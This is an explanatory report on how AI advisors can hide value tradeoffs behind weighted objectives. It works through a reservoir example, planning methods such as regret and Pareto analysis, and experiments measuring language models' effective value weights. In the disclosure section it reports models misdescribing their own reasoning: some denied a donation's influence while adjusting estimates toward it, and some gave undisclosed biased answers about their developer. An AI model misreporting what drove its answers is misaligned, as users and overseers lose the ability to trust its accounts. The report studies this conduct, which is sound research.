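# Making AI recommendations robust to disagreement over value weights

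## How a weighted objective can hide a value choice

An AI advisor is an AI system that recommends a course of action to the people who will decide. Many decisions involve several goals that conflict. A reservoir operator, for example, wants water for towns and farms, a healthy river downstream and a low risk of floods, but no schedule of water releases is best for all three. Before an advisor can name one best plan, someone or something has to set how much of one goal is worth giving up for another. People disagree about these tradeoffs, yet they can receive a recommendation with no sign that this choice was made.

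Planners in water, climate policy and infrastructure have worked on a version of this problem since the 1990s. Their methods include scenario discovery, regret analysis and Pareto exploration. It is still unclear whether these methods can stop an AI advisor from hiding a value choice. Direct tests on AI systems are few and recent, so much of the case for using the methods on AI is inferred from experience in planning.

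### Three plans for one reservoir

An objective is one thing on which an analyst scores a plan, such as water supply or flood safety. A value weight is a number that sets how much one objective counts relative to the others. The analyst multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the products to get a weighted objective, a single score used to rank the plans. Governments routinely use this method. The British government's guidance for officials, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, describes a version in which the best plan on each objective gets 100 points and the worst gets 0, and a workshop of experts and stakeholders agrees on the weights.

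Suppose an analyst scores three plans for a reservoir from 0 to 1 on water supply and river ecology. Plan A favours supply, plan B favours the river, and plan C is middling on both. The last three columns give the weighted totals, with the weight on supply listed first.

| Plan | Supply | Ecology | Weights 0.6/0.4 | Weights 0.4/0.6 | Supply scale halved, weights 0.5/0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
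| A | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

Plan A ranks first when supply has a weight of 0.6, and plan B ranks first when the weights are swapped, even though the evidence about rainfall and fish is the same. An advisor that reports only "choose plan A" is therefore presenting a judgement about priorities as a finding about water.

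A ranking by weighted objective never puts plan C first. On the original scales, C's total is 0.45 at any pair of weights that add up to 1, while the better of A and B always reaches at least 0.5. Yet a valley split between farmers and anglers might well settle on C. A plan is Pareto-optimal when no other available plan does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A beats C on supply but loses to it on ecology, while B beats C on ecology but loses to it on supply. All three plans are therefore Pareto-optimal, and together they make up the Pareto set.

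Regret is how far a plan falls short of the best available plan, given one set of weights or one future. A future is one combination of uncertain conditions, such as rainfall and demand, in which an analyst simulates a plan. At weights of 0.6/0.4, for instance, choosing B instead of A gives up 0.2. The minimax regret rule selects the plan whose largest regret is smallest.

The reservoir example is simplified and its plans are deliberately extreme, but changing the weights can also reverse the ranking of less extreme options. In an illustration from the British guidance with four options and four criteria, option A leads option C by 85 points to 78.5. Raising the weight of the second criterion from 50 to 60 percent, at the expense of two others, puts C ahead by 83 to 82.5. The guidance calls the new gap marginal and sensibly advises further discussion of the two leading options. But that discussion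 happens only if someone recalculates the scores with other weights and shows the result to the people deciding.

### Deep uncertainty includes disagreement about values

The planning methods come from the study of deep uncertainty, which the field defines broadly. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) say that deep uncertainty exists when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the model that links actions to consequences, the probabilities to put into it, or how to value the outcomes. RAND, the research organisation where they worked, still includes all three in its current summary, *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, and words the last one as "how to weigh and value" alternative outcomes.

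The last part of that definition matters most for an AI advisor with a weighted objective, but it is often left out. The essay *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty* (2014) cites the 2003 book for a definition that covers only models and probabilities. The essay does mention clashing ethical frameworks, but treats them as separate from deep uncertainty. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems*, an article in a water-planning journal, instead explains that the full definition implies an analyst faces alternative sets of weights in the same way as alternative models and inputs.

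An analyst who works from the short definition can test a plan in ten thousand futures with one set of weights and then call the plan robust. The plan may be robust across futures, meaning that it performs acceptably in many of them. But the test doesn't show whether the plan is robust across value weights, which would require its performance to be acceptable to people who weigh supply and ecology differently. Lempert and his co-authors asked for strategies that do reasonably well compared with the alternatives, both over many futures and under the "many value systems" of the parties.

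### Four places where the choice can hide

The weights are the obvious place to look for a hidden value choice, and in some ways the easiest to deal with, because a reader who knows they exist can ask for them.

Scaling is harder to spot. The equal weights in the last column of the table sound neutral, but the supply scores have been halved, so B now beats A by two to one. An analyst might halve the scale in good faith, for example by switching from scoring supply against the best plan on offer to scoring it against the region's total demand, of which the best plan meets half. On the halved scale, even weights of 0.6/0.4, which seem to favour supply, put B first by 0.40 to 0.30. Doubling the weight on supply relative to ecology, to 0.75/0.25, restores the old ranking. *Uses and misuses of multicriteria decision analysis (MCDA) in environmental decision making* (2008) makes the general point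 that, in a weighted average, changing the scoring scales while holding the weights constant can change the ranking.

A value weight is closer to an exchange rate than to a statement of importance, because it has meaning only together with the units on both sides. The British guidance gives the example of buying a family car. Safety matters a great deal to most buyers, but if every car on the list is about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it hardly separates the choices. The guidance therefore has participants weigh the swing from the worst option to the best on each criterion, a technique called swing weighting. However, Parnell and Trainor (2009), writing for systems engineers, observed that many analysts who don't know the mathematics set weights by importance alone. An AI advisor would disclose very little by publishing its weights without its scales.

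Analysts list the objectives before weighting them. Suppose the analyst splits ecology into fish and wetlands, and each plan scores the same on both as it did on ecology. Three equal weights now give B a total of 0.67 and A a total of 0.33, although nobody's stated priorities have changed. The British guidance guards against some of this by requiring that performance on one criterion should not directly influence performance on another. An objective missing from the list, by contrast, has a weight of zero. The simulation model behind Lempert and colleagues' 2003 study had no component for education, so they could not count schooling as a benefit or test policies that promote it. They conceded that anyone who thinks education crucial to sustainable development could easily challenge the analysis. The choice of which objectives, measures, limits and options enter an analysis is called problem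 framing, and a person who sees only the final ranking cannot tell what the framing left out.

Thresholds and time horizons can have the same effect as weights, but less visibly. If a plan must score at least 0.4 on both objectives, only plan C survives, but if it must score at least 0.5 on supply, only plan A does. A satisficing measure is the share of futures in which a plan meets a stated threshold, so whoever sets the threshold decides which failures count. Lempert and colleagues discounted future gains and losses, so that near ones counted more than distant ones. When they tried out one of their measures on past centuries, they used a discount rate of 2 percent a year, at which a gain a hundred years away counts for about a seventh of the same gain today. They noted that other discount rates would produce further measures of success, but left those out of the study.

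The same study also shows a good way to make such choices visible. It scored every scenario in four ways. One measure counted only income and life expectancy in the rich countries of the "North". Another covered the whole world, weighted by population. The other two each added the state of the environment to one of these. The study did not present any of the four as the right one, and it stated explicitly that they stood for points of view in the literature and could not represent the values of actual people.

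### Three kinds of AI advisor

How well the choice is hidden depends a good deal on how the advisor works.

The simplest kind is an optimiser with a written objective. It searches the available plans for the one with the highest weighted score. Anyone with access to the formula can read its weights and scales, change a weight from 0.6 to 0.4, and run the program again. If the value choice stays hidden, it is usually because the program's owners publish only the winning plan.

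A learned controller, by contrast, acquires its behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation and receives a numerical reward for the results. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how this usually works for a reservoir with a power plant. An engineer sets a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for power output and a negative reward for each period in which farms go short of water. The engineer then trains the controller, watches what it does and adjusts the numbers, repeating this until the behaviour looks acceptable.

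Hayes and colleagues object that this lets engineers decide the trade-off, when that decision belongs with the government or whoever else is responsible for the reservoir. The engineers must guess both what the decision makers want and what a given reward will produce. The second guess is difficult because doubling the reward for power does not double the power. Although the numbers are written down, as in an optimiser, a reader can infer little about the trade-off the controller will make, even from an honest list of rewards.

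There is some evidence that the trial-and-error routine also misses good solutions. Hayes and colleagues point to two studies of a controller for a wet clutch, which has to engage quickly and smoothly. The first study combined the two aims in one reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several ways of combining them and found some controllers that did better. This example covers only one machine with two objectives, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often. Hayes and colleagues propose computing all the policies that could be optimal for somebody and letting the decision makers inspect them before choosing.

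The third kind of advisor is a language model with no written weights. A person describes the reservoir and the plans in ordinary prose, and the model replies with a recommendation and some reasons. Its tendency to favour supply or ecology comes from training on text and on judgements of its answers. The model will produce weights if asked, but those numbers may have played no part in its advice. Researchers have to infer the effective weights from many of the model's choices. Most people now meet this kind of advisor, and the planning methods were not designed for it.

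### Where the planning methods come from

Robust decision making, the oldest of these frameworks, grew out of arguments at RAND in the 1980s about combat simulations that nobody could validate. Its developers proposed to give up on prediction and instead run a model many times under different assumptions, looking for plans that perform well across them. The 2003 book applied this approach to global sustainable development, with RAND experts standing in for the stakeholders. Water engineers also took it up, and *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015) describes their field's shift from expected utility, which averages outcomes weighted by their probability, to methods that identify a plan's weak points before anyone assigns likelihoods. In *Many objective robust decision making for complex environmental systems undergoing change*, Kasprzyk, Nataraj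 and colleagues (2013) combined the RAND method with many-objective search. A computer searches for the plans in the Pareto set, then tests each one in a wide range of futures.

The three methods produce different kinds of results. Scenario discovery searches many simulated cases for simple conditions under which a plan fails. *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) describes the resulting scenarios as sets of futures in which a policy misses its goals. A planner might learn that plan A fails when demand grows quickly and a drought lasts more than three years. The method can treat value weights as another uncertain condition, but someone still has to choose the goals that define failure.

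Regret analysis is meant to measure how much is lost by making the wrong choice. Lempert and colleagues define regret for one value function at a time, so an analyst studying disagreement has to repeat the calculation for each party's values. They also cite a warning from L. J. Savage, the statistician who formulated minimax regret. He warned that when a group uses the rule, it ignores how many people hold each view, and participants can manipulate the outcome by lying about the weights they give to different futures.

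Pareto exploration makes the most direct promise about weights, that people can put off choosing them until they have seen what they would give up with each choice. *Many objective robust decision making for managing an ecosystem* (2015) explains that a utility function fixed in advance often cannot capture the preferences of diverse decision makers. The people deciding about the reservoir would see A, B and C side by side, including C, and argue about those. But somebody would still have scored those plans only on supply and ecology. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* raises this as a limit of robust decision making, which starts by having the parties agree on the outcomes of interest and the boundary of the system. Once the analysts have built their models, both are hard and often expensive to revise.

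## Experiments that measure the weights inside AI advice

Researchers usually infer a language model's value weights from its answers with a conjoint experiment, a method political scientists use to study voters. The researcher describes an option by several features, varies them independently and records how the responses change. For the reservoir, the researcher would ask a model to rate many plans in which supply is high or low and the river is healthy or not. If high supply raises the model's average rating by 20 points and a healthy river raises it by 10, the model is rating plans as if going from low to high supply counted twice as much as going from an unhealthy river to a healthy one.

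### Seven outcomes and 64,000 answers

*Left Leaning Models* (Chupilkin, 2025) used this method to find the weights behind economic advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played an official, such as a finance minister deciding whether to recommend a large stimulus package. Each prompt listed staff projections for seven outcomes: growth, inequality, environmental harm, public debt, inflation, unemployment and the risk of financial instability. The model had to reply with only a whole number from 0 (definitely reject) to 100 (definitely adopt).

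Each outcome took one of two levels, high or low, which gives 128 combinations. Chupilkin paired every combination with five policies (fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate decision, trade liberalisation, tax reform and regulatory reform), making 640 short scenarios, or vignettes. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so Chupilkin ran each vignette 100 times, producing 64,000 answers.

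The last step was a linear regression, which finds the numbers that best predict the scores:

score = baseline + b₁ × (growth high) + b₂ × (inequality high) + … + b₇ × (unemployment high) + error

Each bracketed term equals 1 when its outcome is high and 0 when it is low. Each coefficient b is therefore the average change in the score when that outcome moves from low to high and the others stay the same. The table's first column of figures covers all five policies. The other columns cover only the stimulus package, which Chupilkin also tested on other models.

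| Outcome at its high level | GPT-4o mini, all policies | GPT-4o mini, stimulus | GPT-4o, stimulus | Claude Sonnet 3.5, stimulus | Gemini 2.0 Flash, stimulus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −15.9 | −17.5 | −36.1 | −41.7 | −22.6 |
| Environmental harm | −14.5 | −11.5 | −22.6 | −10.4 | −15.4 |
| Inequality | −14.3 | −12.5 | −16.3 | −9.9 | −17.4 |
| Financial instability | −12.7 | −12.9 | −15.0 | −6.7 | −13.2 |
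| Public debt | −9.0 | −9.0 | −17.7 | −5.8 | −12.4 |
| Inflation | −7.1 | −5.9 | −6.9 | −2.4 | −11.9 |
| Growth | +2.9 | +2.2 | +6.3 | +2.6 | −0.9 |

Based on the pooled figures, a policy that lowered unemployment but raised debt and inflation would barely change GPT-4o mini's score, which would gain 15.9 points for the lower unemployment and lose 16.1 for the higher debt and inflation. This weighting can shape the model's advice without anyone having specified it.

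The weighted sum accounts for 82% of the variation in scores in the pooled data (an R-squared of 0.82) and about 84% to 85% for each policy alone, so a person with the coefficients could predict most of GPT-4o mini's advice without consulting the model. The predictions are close to the actual averages even at the extremes. Given the average score of 61.4, the coefficients imply a score of 99.6 for the best possible combination of outcomes and 23.2 for the worst, and the actual averages were 99.3 and 25.9.

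A good fit doesn't show that the model computes a weighted sum internally, because many procedures whose output rises and falls steadily with the seven outcomes would fit about as well. This matters little to people who receive the advice, because the effective weights determine what they are told.

### A coefficient depends on the step behind it

The experiment's design explains much of the small coefficient on growth, which looks like the most surprising result. Even in the "low" condition, growth rose by 0.5 percentage points above the baseline forecast, and in the "high" condition it rose by 2. Inflation varied more, from about 2 percent to 5. The inflation coefficient is 2.4 times the growth coefficient, but the two are close per percentage point, at 2.4 points of score for inflation and 2.0 for growth. Swing weighting is meant to handle this dependence of coefficients on the ranges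 tested. Environmental harm had no numerical range, since the prompt described it only as an increase or decrease in emissions and local pollution.

Chupilkin concludes that the models lean left on economic policy because they respond more to jobs, inequality and the environment than to growth, debt and inflation. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the models have stable weights. The ranking might have been different if the two growth levels had been a 2-point fall and a 2-point rise. With only two levels per outcome, the experiment also couldn't detect a threshold, such as a level of inflation above which a model rejects nearly everything. Chupilkin acknowledges that binary outcomes, sparse context and a single immediate score limit the experiment, and calls it a proof of concept.

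The claim that results are "remarkably consistent" across models also needs qualification. All five models responded most to unemployment, but GPT-4o weighted it about twice as heavily as public debt, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 about seven times. A government that switched between these two models would get a different trade-off between jobs and debt, and might not notice. The weighted sum also fitted the two Claude models less well, with an R-squared of 0.69 for Claude Haiku 3.5 and 0.79 for Sonnet.

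### Newer models in medicine and finance

These models are now old, and nobody seems to have rerun the economic experiment on models from 2026. The nearest equivalent is in medicine. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 50 clinical dilemmas. In one, the doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient against their will or discharge them. Tags hidden from the models recorded whether each option promoted, violated or did not affect each of four values: the patient's autonomy, the patient's benefit, the avoidance of harm, and justice. Each model wrote its advice in ordinary prose ten times per case, and a second model extracted the decision.

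The regression resembles Chupilkin's, but it predicts the odds of choosing one option from the difference between the two options' tags. Chandak and colleagues converted the coefficients into shares that add up to 100 percent. They could rule out equal weights for ten of the twelve models. GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro gave autonomy between 6 and 13 percent, while the pooled answers of 25 American physicians gave it 44 percent. The other eight models' weights differed from the pooled physicians' weights no more than individual physicians' weights often did.

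So newer models also have measurable weights when they answer in free text, but the exact shares are less certain. When other physicians retagged the cases, the top value stayed the same for only six of the twelve models, and the full order of the four values stayed the same for only two. The comparison with physicians changed less, and mostly the same models were closest to the panel and furthest from it.

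Investment choices avoid the tagging problem because their features are already numbers. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models menus of assets, each with an expected return and a standard deviation as the measure of risk. For models with public internals, they didn't have to infer preferences from repeated answers. Before a model writes "A" or "B", it computes a score for each, called a logit, and the two scores fix the odds:

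ln(P(A) / P(B)) = (u(A) − u(B)) / τ

Here P is the probability of an answer, u is its logit and τ is the temperature, which controls randomness. The gap between the logits measures how strongly the model favours one asset. All twelve models were risk-averse, but to different degrees, so they chose different portfolios from the same menu.

Buchanan and Foster also tested whether these preferences were coherent. The models ranked assets consistently and rejected assets that were plainly worse. However, moving an asset within the menu could change how much the model valued it, and adding a third asset that nobody should want could change how strongly the model preferred one of the other two. These changes mostly preserved the order of the preferences but not their strength. An advisor choosing between two close options could therefore change its recommendation because of where they appear on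 the menu or what else is on it.

### Choices that are harder to read as weights

Other experiments put models in richer situations, where it is harder to tell a value weight from something else. In a simulation from Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, a language model assigns tasks, one after another, to twelve smaller models of unequal ability. Efficiency is measured by correct answers relative to cost, and it rises when the strongest models get more of the work. Fairness is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it rises when the work is spread more evenly and reaches 1 when shares are equal. Twenty models each assigned the tasks in 63 versions of the simulation, with 50 tasks per version.

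The models' fairness scores ranged from 0.42 for GPT-5-High to 0.64 for Kimi K2, while random assignment scored 0.82. Shi and colleagues infer that most models are utilitarian by default and give up equality for output. But no model's efficiency exceeded 70, while a simple rule that favoured the best performers reached 122. Kimi K2 also beat GPT-5-High on both fairness and efficiency (48 against 44), which a difference in weights alone can't explain. Shi and colleagues also found that some of the strongest chat models relied on recipients' initial ratings even when later results contradicted them, so part of the measured inequality probably comes from poor judgement about who performs well.

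The leaderboard's ranking also depends on a value choice. Its score multiplies fairness by efficiency, and by that measure random assignment beats fifteen of the twenty models. A weighted sum of the two could produce a different order.

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, took 5,728 dilemmas from posts on four Reddit advice forums. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city or staying in a small town. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and the researchers grouped the 2,288 values into four broad ones. Then GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked an option in every dilemma, without explaining. A value's winning rate is how often its option was picked over an option backed by another value, averaged over the three other values.

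"Benevolence and connection" had the lowest winning rate in all three models, and "exploration and growth" clearly beat it. Reversing the order of the options left about 92.5 percent of choices unchanged, so the pattern is not mainly an effect of position. A winning rate is a looser measure of weight than a conjoint coefficient, because the study did not vary the options independently. For example, people who ask strangers whether to end a friendship may already have good reasons to end it, in which case the caring option would often lose whatever sensible weight a model gave to caring. Chen and colleagues compared the models with one another, not with people facing the same choices. They also assumed that each option had one dominant value, which they list as a limitation.

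The closest of these experiments to infrastructure planning is a simulated referendum in *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025). A language model voted on behalf of each of Chicago's 77 community areas. The ballot listed 27 policies, covering every combination of three levels each of bus fare, sales tax and driver fee. A travel model estimated each policy's costs and travel times, and the simulated residents ranked their top five policies.

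With GPT-4o, the same policy won all ten rounds: a 1 percent sales tax, a 75-cent fare and a 50-cent driver fee. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that policy won only four rounds, and one that halved the tax won the other six. When the researchers added local data on incomes and travel, the two models no longer had any winning policies in common. Neither language model chose the 1.5 percent tax that came out best in the travel model, whether the goal was to maximise total benefit or the position of the worst-off traveller.

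Yan and colleagues describe this as an aversion to taxation in the models. The instructions may partly explain it, because they told each voter to consider disposable income, then spending on non-essentials, then access to daily destinations. The first two both concern money left in the household, so a tax counts against a policy twice. Splitting ecology into fish and wetlands caused the same double counting in the reservoir plans.

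### How far a prompt can move the weights

Chandak and colleagues paraphrased the value-laden sentences in their medical cases, in some versions changing every word. On average, fewer than 9 percent of decisions flipped, compared with 3 percent when they asked again without changing anything. Reversing the ethical content of those sentences flipped 23 percent of decisions. A robustness check that used only paraphrases would therefore find the weights fairly stable.

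The task in which the question is asked matters much more. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, gave five models the same pairwise choices in a neutral setting and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The ranking of broad categories of outcome stayed roughly the same, but the exchange rates between outcomes, such as how many lives in one region equal one life in another, shifted by a median factor of 2.47. If the exchange rate between supply and ecology moved that far, weights of 0.6/0.4 could become about 0.38/0.62, which is enough to put plan B ahead of plan A. In a companion test that ranked countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context of the five models, so the effect is not confined to weak models.

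Assigned roles may have a similar effect. In Chupilkin's experiment, high inflation counted against a policy by 5 to 6 points in four of the scenarios, but by 12.9 points when GPT-4o mini played a central bank governor voting on interest rates. The role and the policy changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A sensible human official would also worry more about inflation in that job, but the user would need to know that the role came with its own set of weights.

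Direct instructions about goals have an even stronger effect. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a psychological model of politeness, in which a speaker comments on something like a friend's bad cake. The model assigns weights to being informative, being kind and how the speaker comes across. Telling language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to be informative or to make the listener feel good shifted the fitted weights in predictable directions, and further than the same instructions shift people's. This helps anyone who wants to set an advisor's weights deliberately, but it also lets whoever writes the hidden instructions set them.

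Persuasion also worked in the task-allocation game. Shi and colleagues tried four additions to the instructions of ten models. Promising rewards for equality and threatening penalties for inequality each raised fairness by 0.08 on average, while appeals to norms or to fairness as a value raised it by 0.03 or less. The threat raised Claude Sonnet 4's fairness from 0.49 to 0.72 but reduced its efficiency by about a quarter. DeepSeek-V3's fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45 when it had to give its reasons in a single sentence. An operator who shortens answers to save money could therefore change the balance between fairness and efficiency without meaning to.

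### Whether models disclose the trade-off

The experiments by Chupilkin and by Chen and colleagues forbade explanations, so they can't show whether a model would have mentioned the trade-off if allowed. In the medical study, which can show this, the models' written advice mentioned an average of 86 percent of the values at stake, with both sides of the dilemma counted equally. Yet in 82 percent of cases, a typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten, and its consistency was almost unrelated to how divided the physicians were. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option was supported by more than 70 percent of the physicians. A patient would usually read that autonomy and safety conflict, then get one firm answer with little sign that another doctor might well have recommended the other option. When Chandak and colleagues removed the instruction to choose, about 99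 percent of responses still recommended one option.

Models can also misdescribe what influenced their answers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that an estimate on one side of a threshold would trigger a donation to a good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave estimates on that side about 90 percent of the time, and GPT-5.6 did so about 58 percent of the time. An unbiased model would do so half the time. Gemini often admitted the influence in its reasoning, whereas the Claude models tended to insist that they were ignoring the donation while they adjusted the estimate until it crossed the threshold. The final answers, which are all that most users read, mostly didn't mention the influence.

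The giraffe question is artificial, and it has a correct answer, unlike a choice between farms and fish. Betley and colleagues also warn against using their results to rank models, because they developed most of the tests on Claude. But they found a similar problem with a more ordinary request. Claude models gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, Claude's developer, than when the user named another company. Their responses often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely disclosed that it had affected the number. *Value Leakage* concerns a model's own preferences about outcomes, so it is only indirect evidence about weights in planning advice, but it gives a reason not to accept a model's assurance of neutrality. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) describes a related failure in advice-giving, in which a model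 states socially desirable values and then doesn't follow them in its response.

A more direct test is to ask a model for its weights and compare them with the weights fitted to its choices. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) reports this comparison for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which made 100 choices on behalf of each of 100 characters. The reported and fitted weights correlated at 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.40 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Training the models on examples of accurate self-report raised the correlations to 0.71 and 0.70 for characters and decisions not included in the training. Developers can therefore improve how accurately models report their weights, though even a correlation of 0.71 leaves about half of the variation in the fitted weights unexplained.

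## What can be proved about weights, Pareto sets and regret

Experiments can estimate the weights behind an advisor's answers, but establishing what a given rule can and cannot select requires proof. The proofs apply to anything that ranks plans by a stated rule, including AI systems and spreadsheets. The three reservoir plans illustrate most of the proofs. Plan A scores 1 on supply and 0 on ecology, plan B scores 0 on supply and 1 on ecology, and plan C scores 0.45 on both.

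### Why no weights select plan C

C's total is 0.45 whatever the weights, which is always below the better of A and B, so C never comes first. On a graph with supply on one axis and ecology on the other, plans with equal weighted totals lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. The best plan is the last one the line touches as it slides outward. C lies below the straight line from A to B, so the sliding line always passes C before at least one of them. If C had scored 0.55 on both objectives, it would lie above the line from A to B and rank first for any supply weight between 0.45 and 0.55.

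Comparing C with a mixture of the other plans shows the same thing. A fair coin toss between A and B gives an average of 0.5 on each objective, which beats C on both. *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2017) proves that, in general, a Pareto-optimal plan that loses to a mixture of other plans never has the best total under positive weights. This is because a mixture's total under any weights is an average of the totals of the plans in it, so if the mixture's total is higher than C's, at least one of those plans must also have a higher total than C. *ParetoChat* (2026), which presents a chat interface for exploring such trade-offs, uses the standard terms, in which A and B are "supported" and C is "unsupported".

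If every weight is above zero, the plan with the highest weighted total is Pareto-optimal, because a plan that matched it on every objective and beat it on at least one would have a higher total. The converse, that every Pareto-optimal plan wins under some weights, is true if the attainable scores, together with all worse ones, form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states this condition for engineering design. The reservoir fails it because no available plan scores 0.5 on both objectives, and a short list of separate plans will often fail it too. When the Pareto set curves inward, weighted sums find only the extreme plans, so the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) calls weighted sums problematic when nobody knows the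 shape in advance.

This limits the most obvious check for a hidden value choice, which is to rerun the advisor with other weights. Rerunning it would show A and B trading places. But if the advisor's choices followed a weighted sum, as GPT-4o mini's ratings roughly did in Chupilkin's experiment, no prompt that only changed its weights would make it recommend C.

Zero weights cause a different problem. If ecology has no weight, a plan that scores 1 on supply and 0.3 on ecology ties with A. The program may return A, even though the other plan would help the river without reducing supply.

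Weighted sums can also misrepresent moderate people. A resident who weighs supply and ecology equally gives A and B 0.5 each and C 0.45, so the most even-handed person in the valley ranks the compromise, C, last. Many real moderates would disagree with that ranking because they would hate to leave either the farms or the river with nothing. Hayes and colleagues point out that preferences like these need a non-linear utility function, which many reinforcement learning methods cannot fit into a single reward.

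An analyst can represent such preferences by taking the square root of each score before weighting it, so that early gains count for more than later ones. C's total is then 0.67, and C ranks first for any supply weight between 0.33 and 0.67. So the problem is weighting the raw scores, and a single formula can still select C. But someone has to choose the curve, and this is another value choice that can go unnoticed.

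### Regret over a set of weights

Regret analysis can work with a whole set of weights, W, instead of a single choice. (Analysts also compute regret across futures, in much the same way.) *RIGA* (2023), which describes a search algorithm that questions its user, builds the definition in three steps. Pairwise maximum regret is the most that choosing plan x instead of plan y could cost under any weights in W. The maximum regret of x is the largest of these figures over all rivals y. Minimax regret then selects the plan whose maximum regret is smallest. The maximum regret of x can be written in one line:

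R(x) = max over w in W of [ max over y of w·f(y) − w·f(x) ]

Here w is one choice of weights from W, f(x) is the list of plan x's scores, and w·f(x) is the plan's weighted total. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) explains the formula as a contest in which the analyst commits to a plan and an adversary then picks the weights that make it look worst.

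The adversary can always find the largest regret on the boundary of W. Against a fixed rival y, the regret is w·(f(y) − f(x)), which changes at a constant rate as the weights move along a straight line, so it is highest at one end of the line. If W has flat sides, the largest regret against y is therefore at a corner, and so is the largest regret over all rivals. With two objectives and a range of supply weights, the corners are the two ends of the range.

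Suppose W contains every possible pair of weights. At one extreme, only supply counts, and the regrets are 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.55 for C. At the other, only ecology counts, and the regrets are 1, 0 and 0.55. The maximum regrets are therefore 1, 1 and 0.55, so minimax regret selects C, even though C does not have the highest weighted score under any pair of weights.

The corner result saves a lot of computing, but it also means that only extreme opinions matter. When W contains all weights, a plan's maximum regret is its largest shortfall on any one objective, as judged by someone who cares only about that objective. Adding a thousand residents with weights between the extremes does not change this maximum. This is an exact case of Savage's warning that the rule's result does not depend on how many people hold each view.

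Not knowing one person's weights is different from knowing that several people disagree. Much of the work on this formula concerns a single user. The program asks questions, uses each answer to exclude some weights, and stops when the minimax regret falls below a tolerance. Suppose a farmer answers that supply matters more and an angler answers that ecology does. A program that treated both answers as evidence about one person's weights would exclude every possibility. Campigotto, Battiti and Passerini (2015), in *Learning Modulo Theories for preference elicitation in hybrid domains*, criticise regret-based methods for being unable to handle contradictory answers. For a group, the analyst has to keep both people's weights in W, and further questions will not remove the disagreement.

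A single person can also have conflicting priorities, such as saving the most lives and protecting their own family. Flanigan and Si (2026) model such people in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. Forcing someone to pick one of two options can hide this conflict or produce an arbitrary answer.

### Whoever sets the range can pick the plan

Someone has to decide which weights belong in W. The table gives each plan's maximum regret for several ranges of the supply weight.

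| Supply weights in W | A | B | C | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | C |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.15 | C |
| 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | three-way tie |
| 0.48 to 0.52 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 | A or B |
| 0.20 to 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.35 | B |
| 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.35 | A |

If the range extends a distance d on either side of 0.5, the maximum regret is 2d for A and B and d + 0.05 for C. C is therefore the sole winner only when d is more than 0.05, so the range must be wider than 0.45 to 0.55. A range that is not centered on 0.5 must also extend past both 0.45 and 0.55 for C to win, but that may not be enough, as the last two rows show.

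Because the rule's choice depends on W, people have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose the farmers' true supply weight is 0.6 and the anglers' is 0.4. If both report honestly, the rule picks C. If the anglers claim 0.2, it picks B, their favourite. The farmers can then restore C by claiming 0.8. An AI advisor that collected weights from the parties and applied minimax regret would reward this behaviour unless it could check the claims.

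The rule's result depends on the scales even when all weights are allowed, so the rule is not neutral. If an analyst halves the supply scores, as in the earlier example, the maximum regrets become 1 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.55 for C, and the rule switches to B. The Pareto set does not change, because halving every supply score keeps the plans in the same order on supply. This is an advantage of Pareto exploration over weighted totals and regret.

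### A losing plan can change the winner

The list of plans matters as much as the range of weights. If W contains all weights but only A and C are available, A's maximum regret is 0.45 (when only ecology counts) and C's is 0.55 (when only supply counts), so the rule picks A. Adding B raises A's maximum regret to 1, because B is much better than A when only ecology counts. C's stays at 0.55, so the rule switches to C, even though it never picks B.

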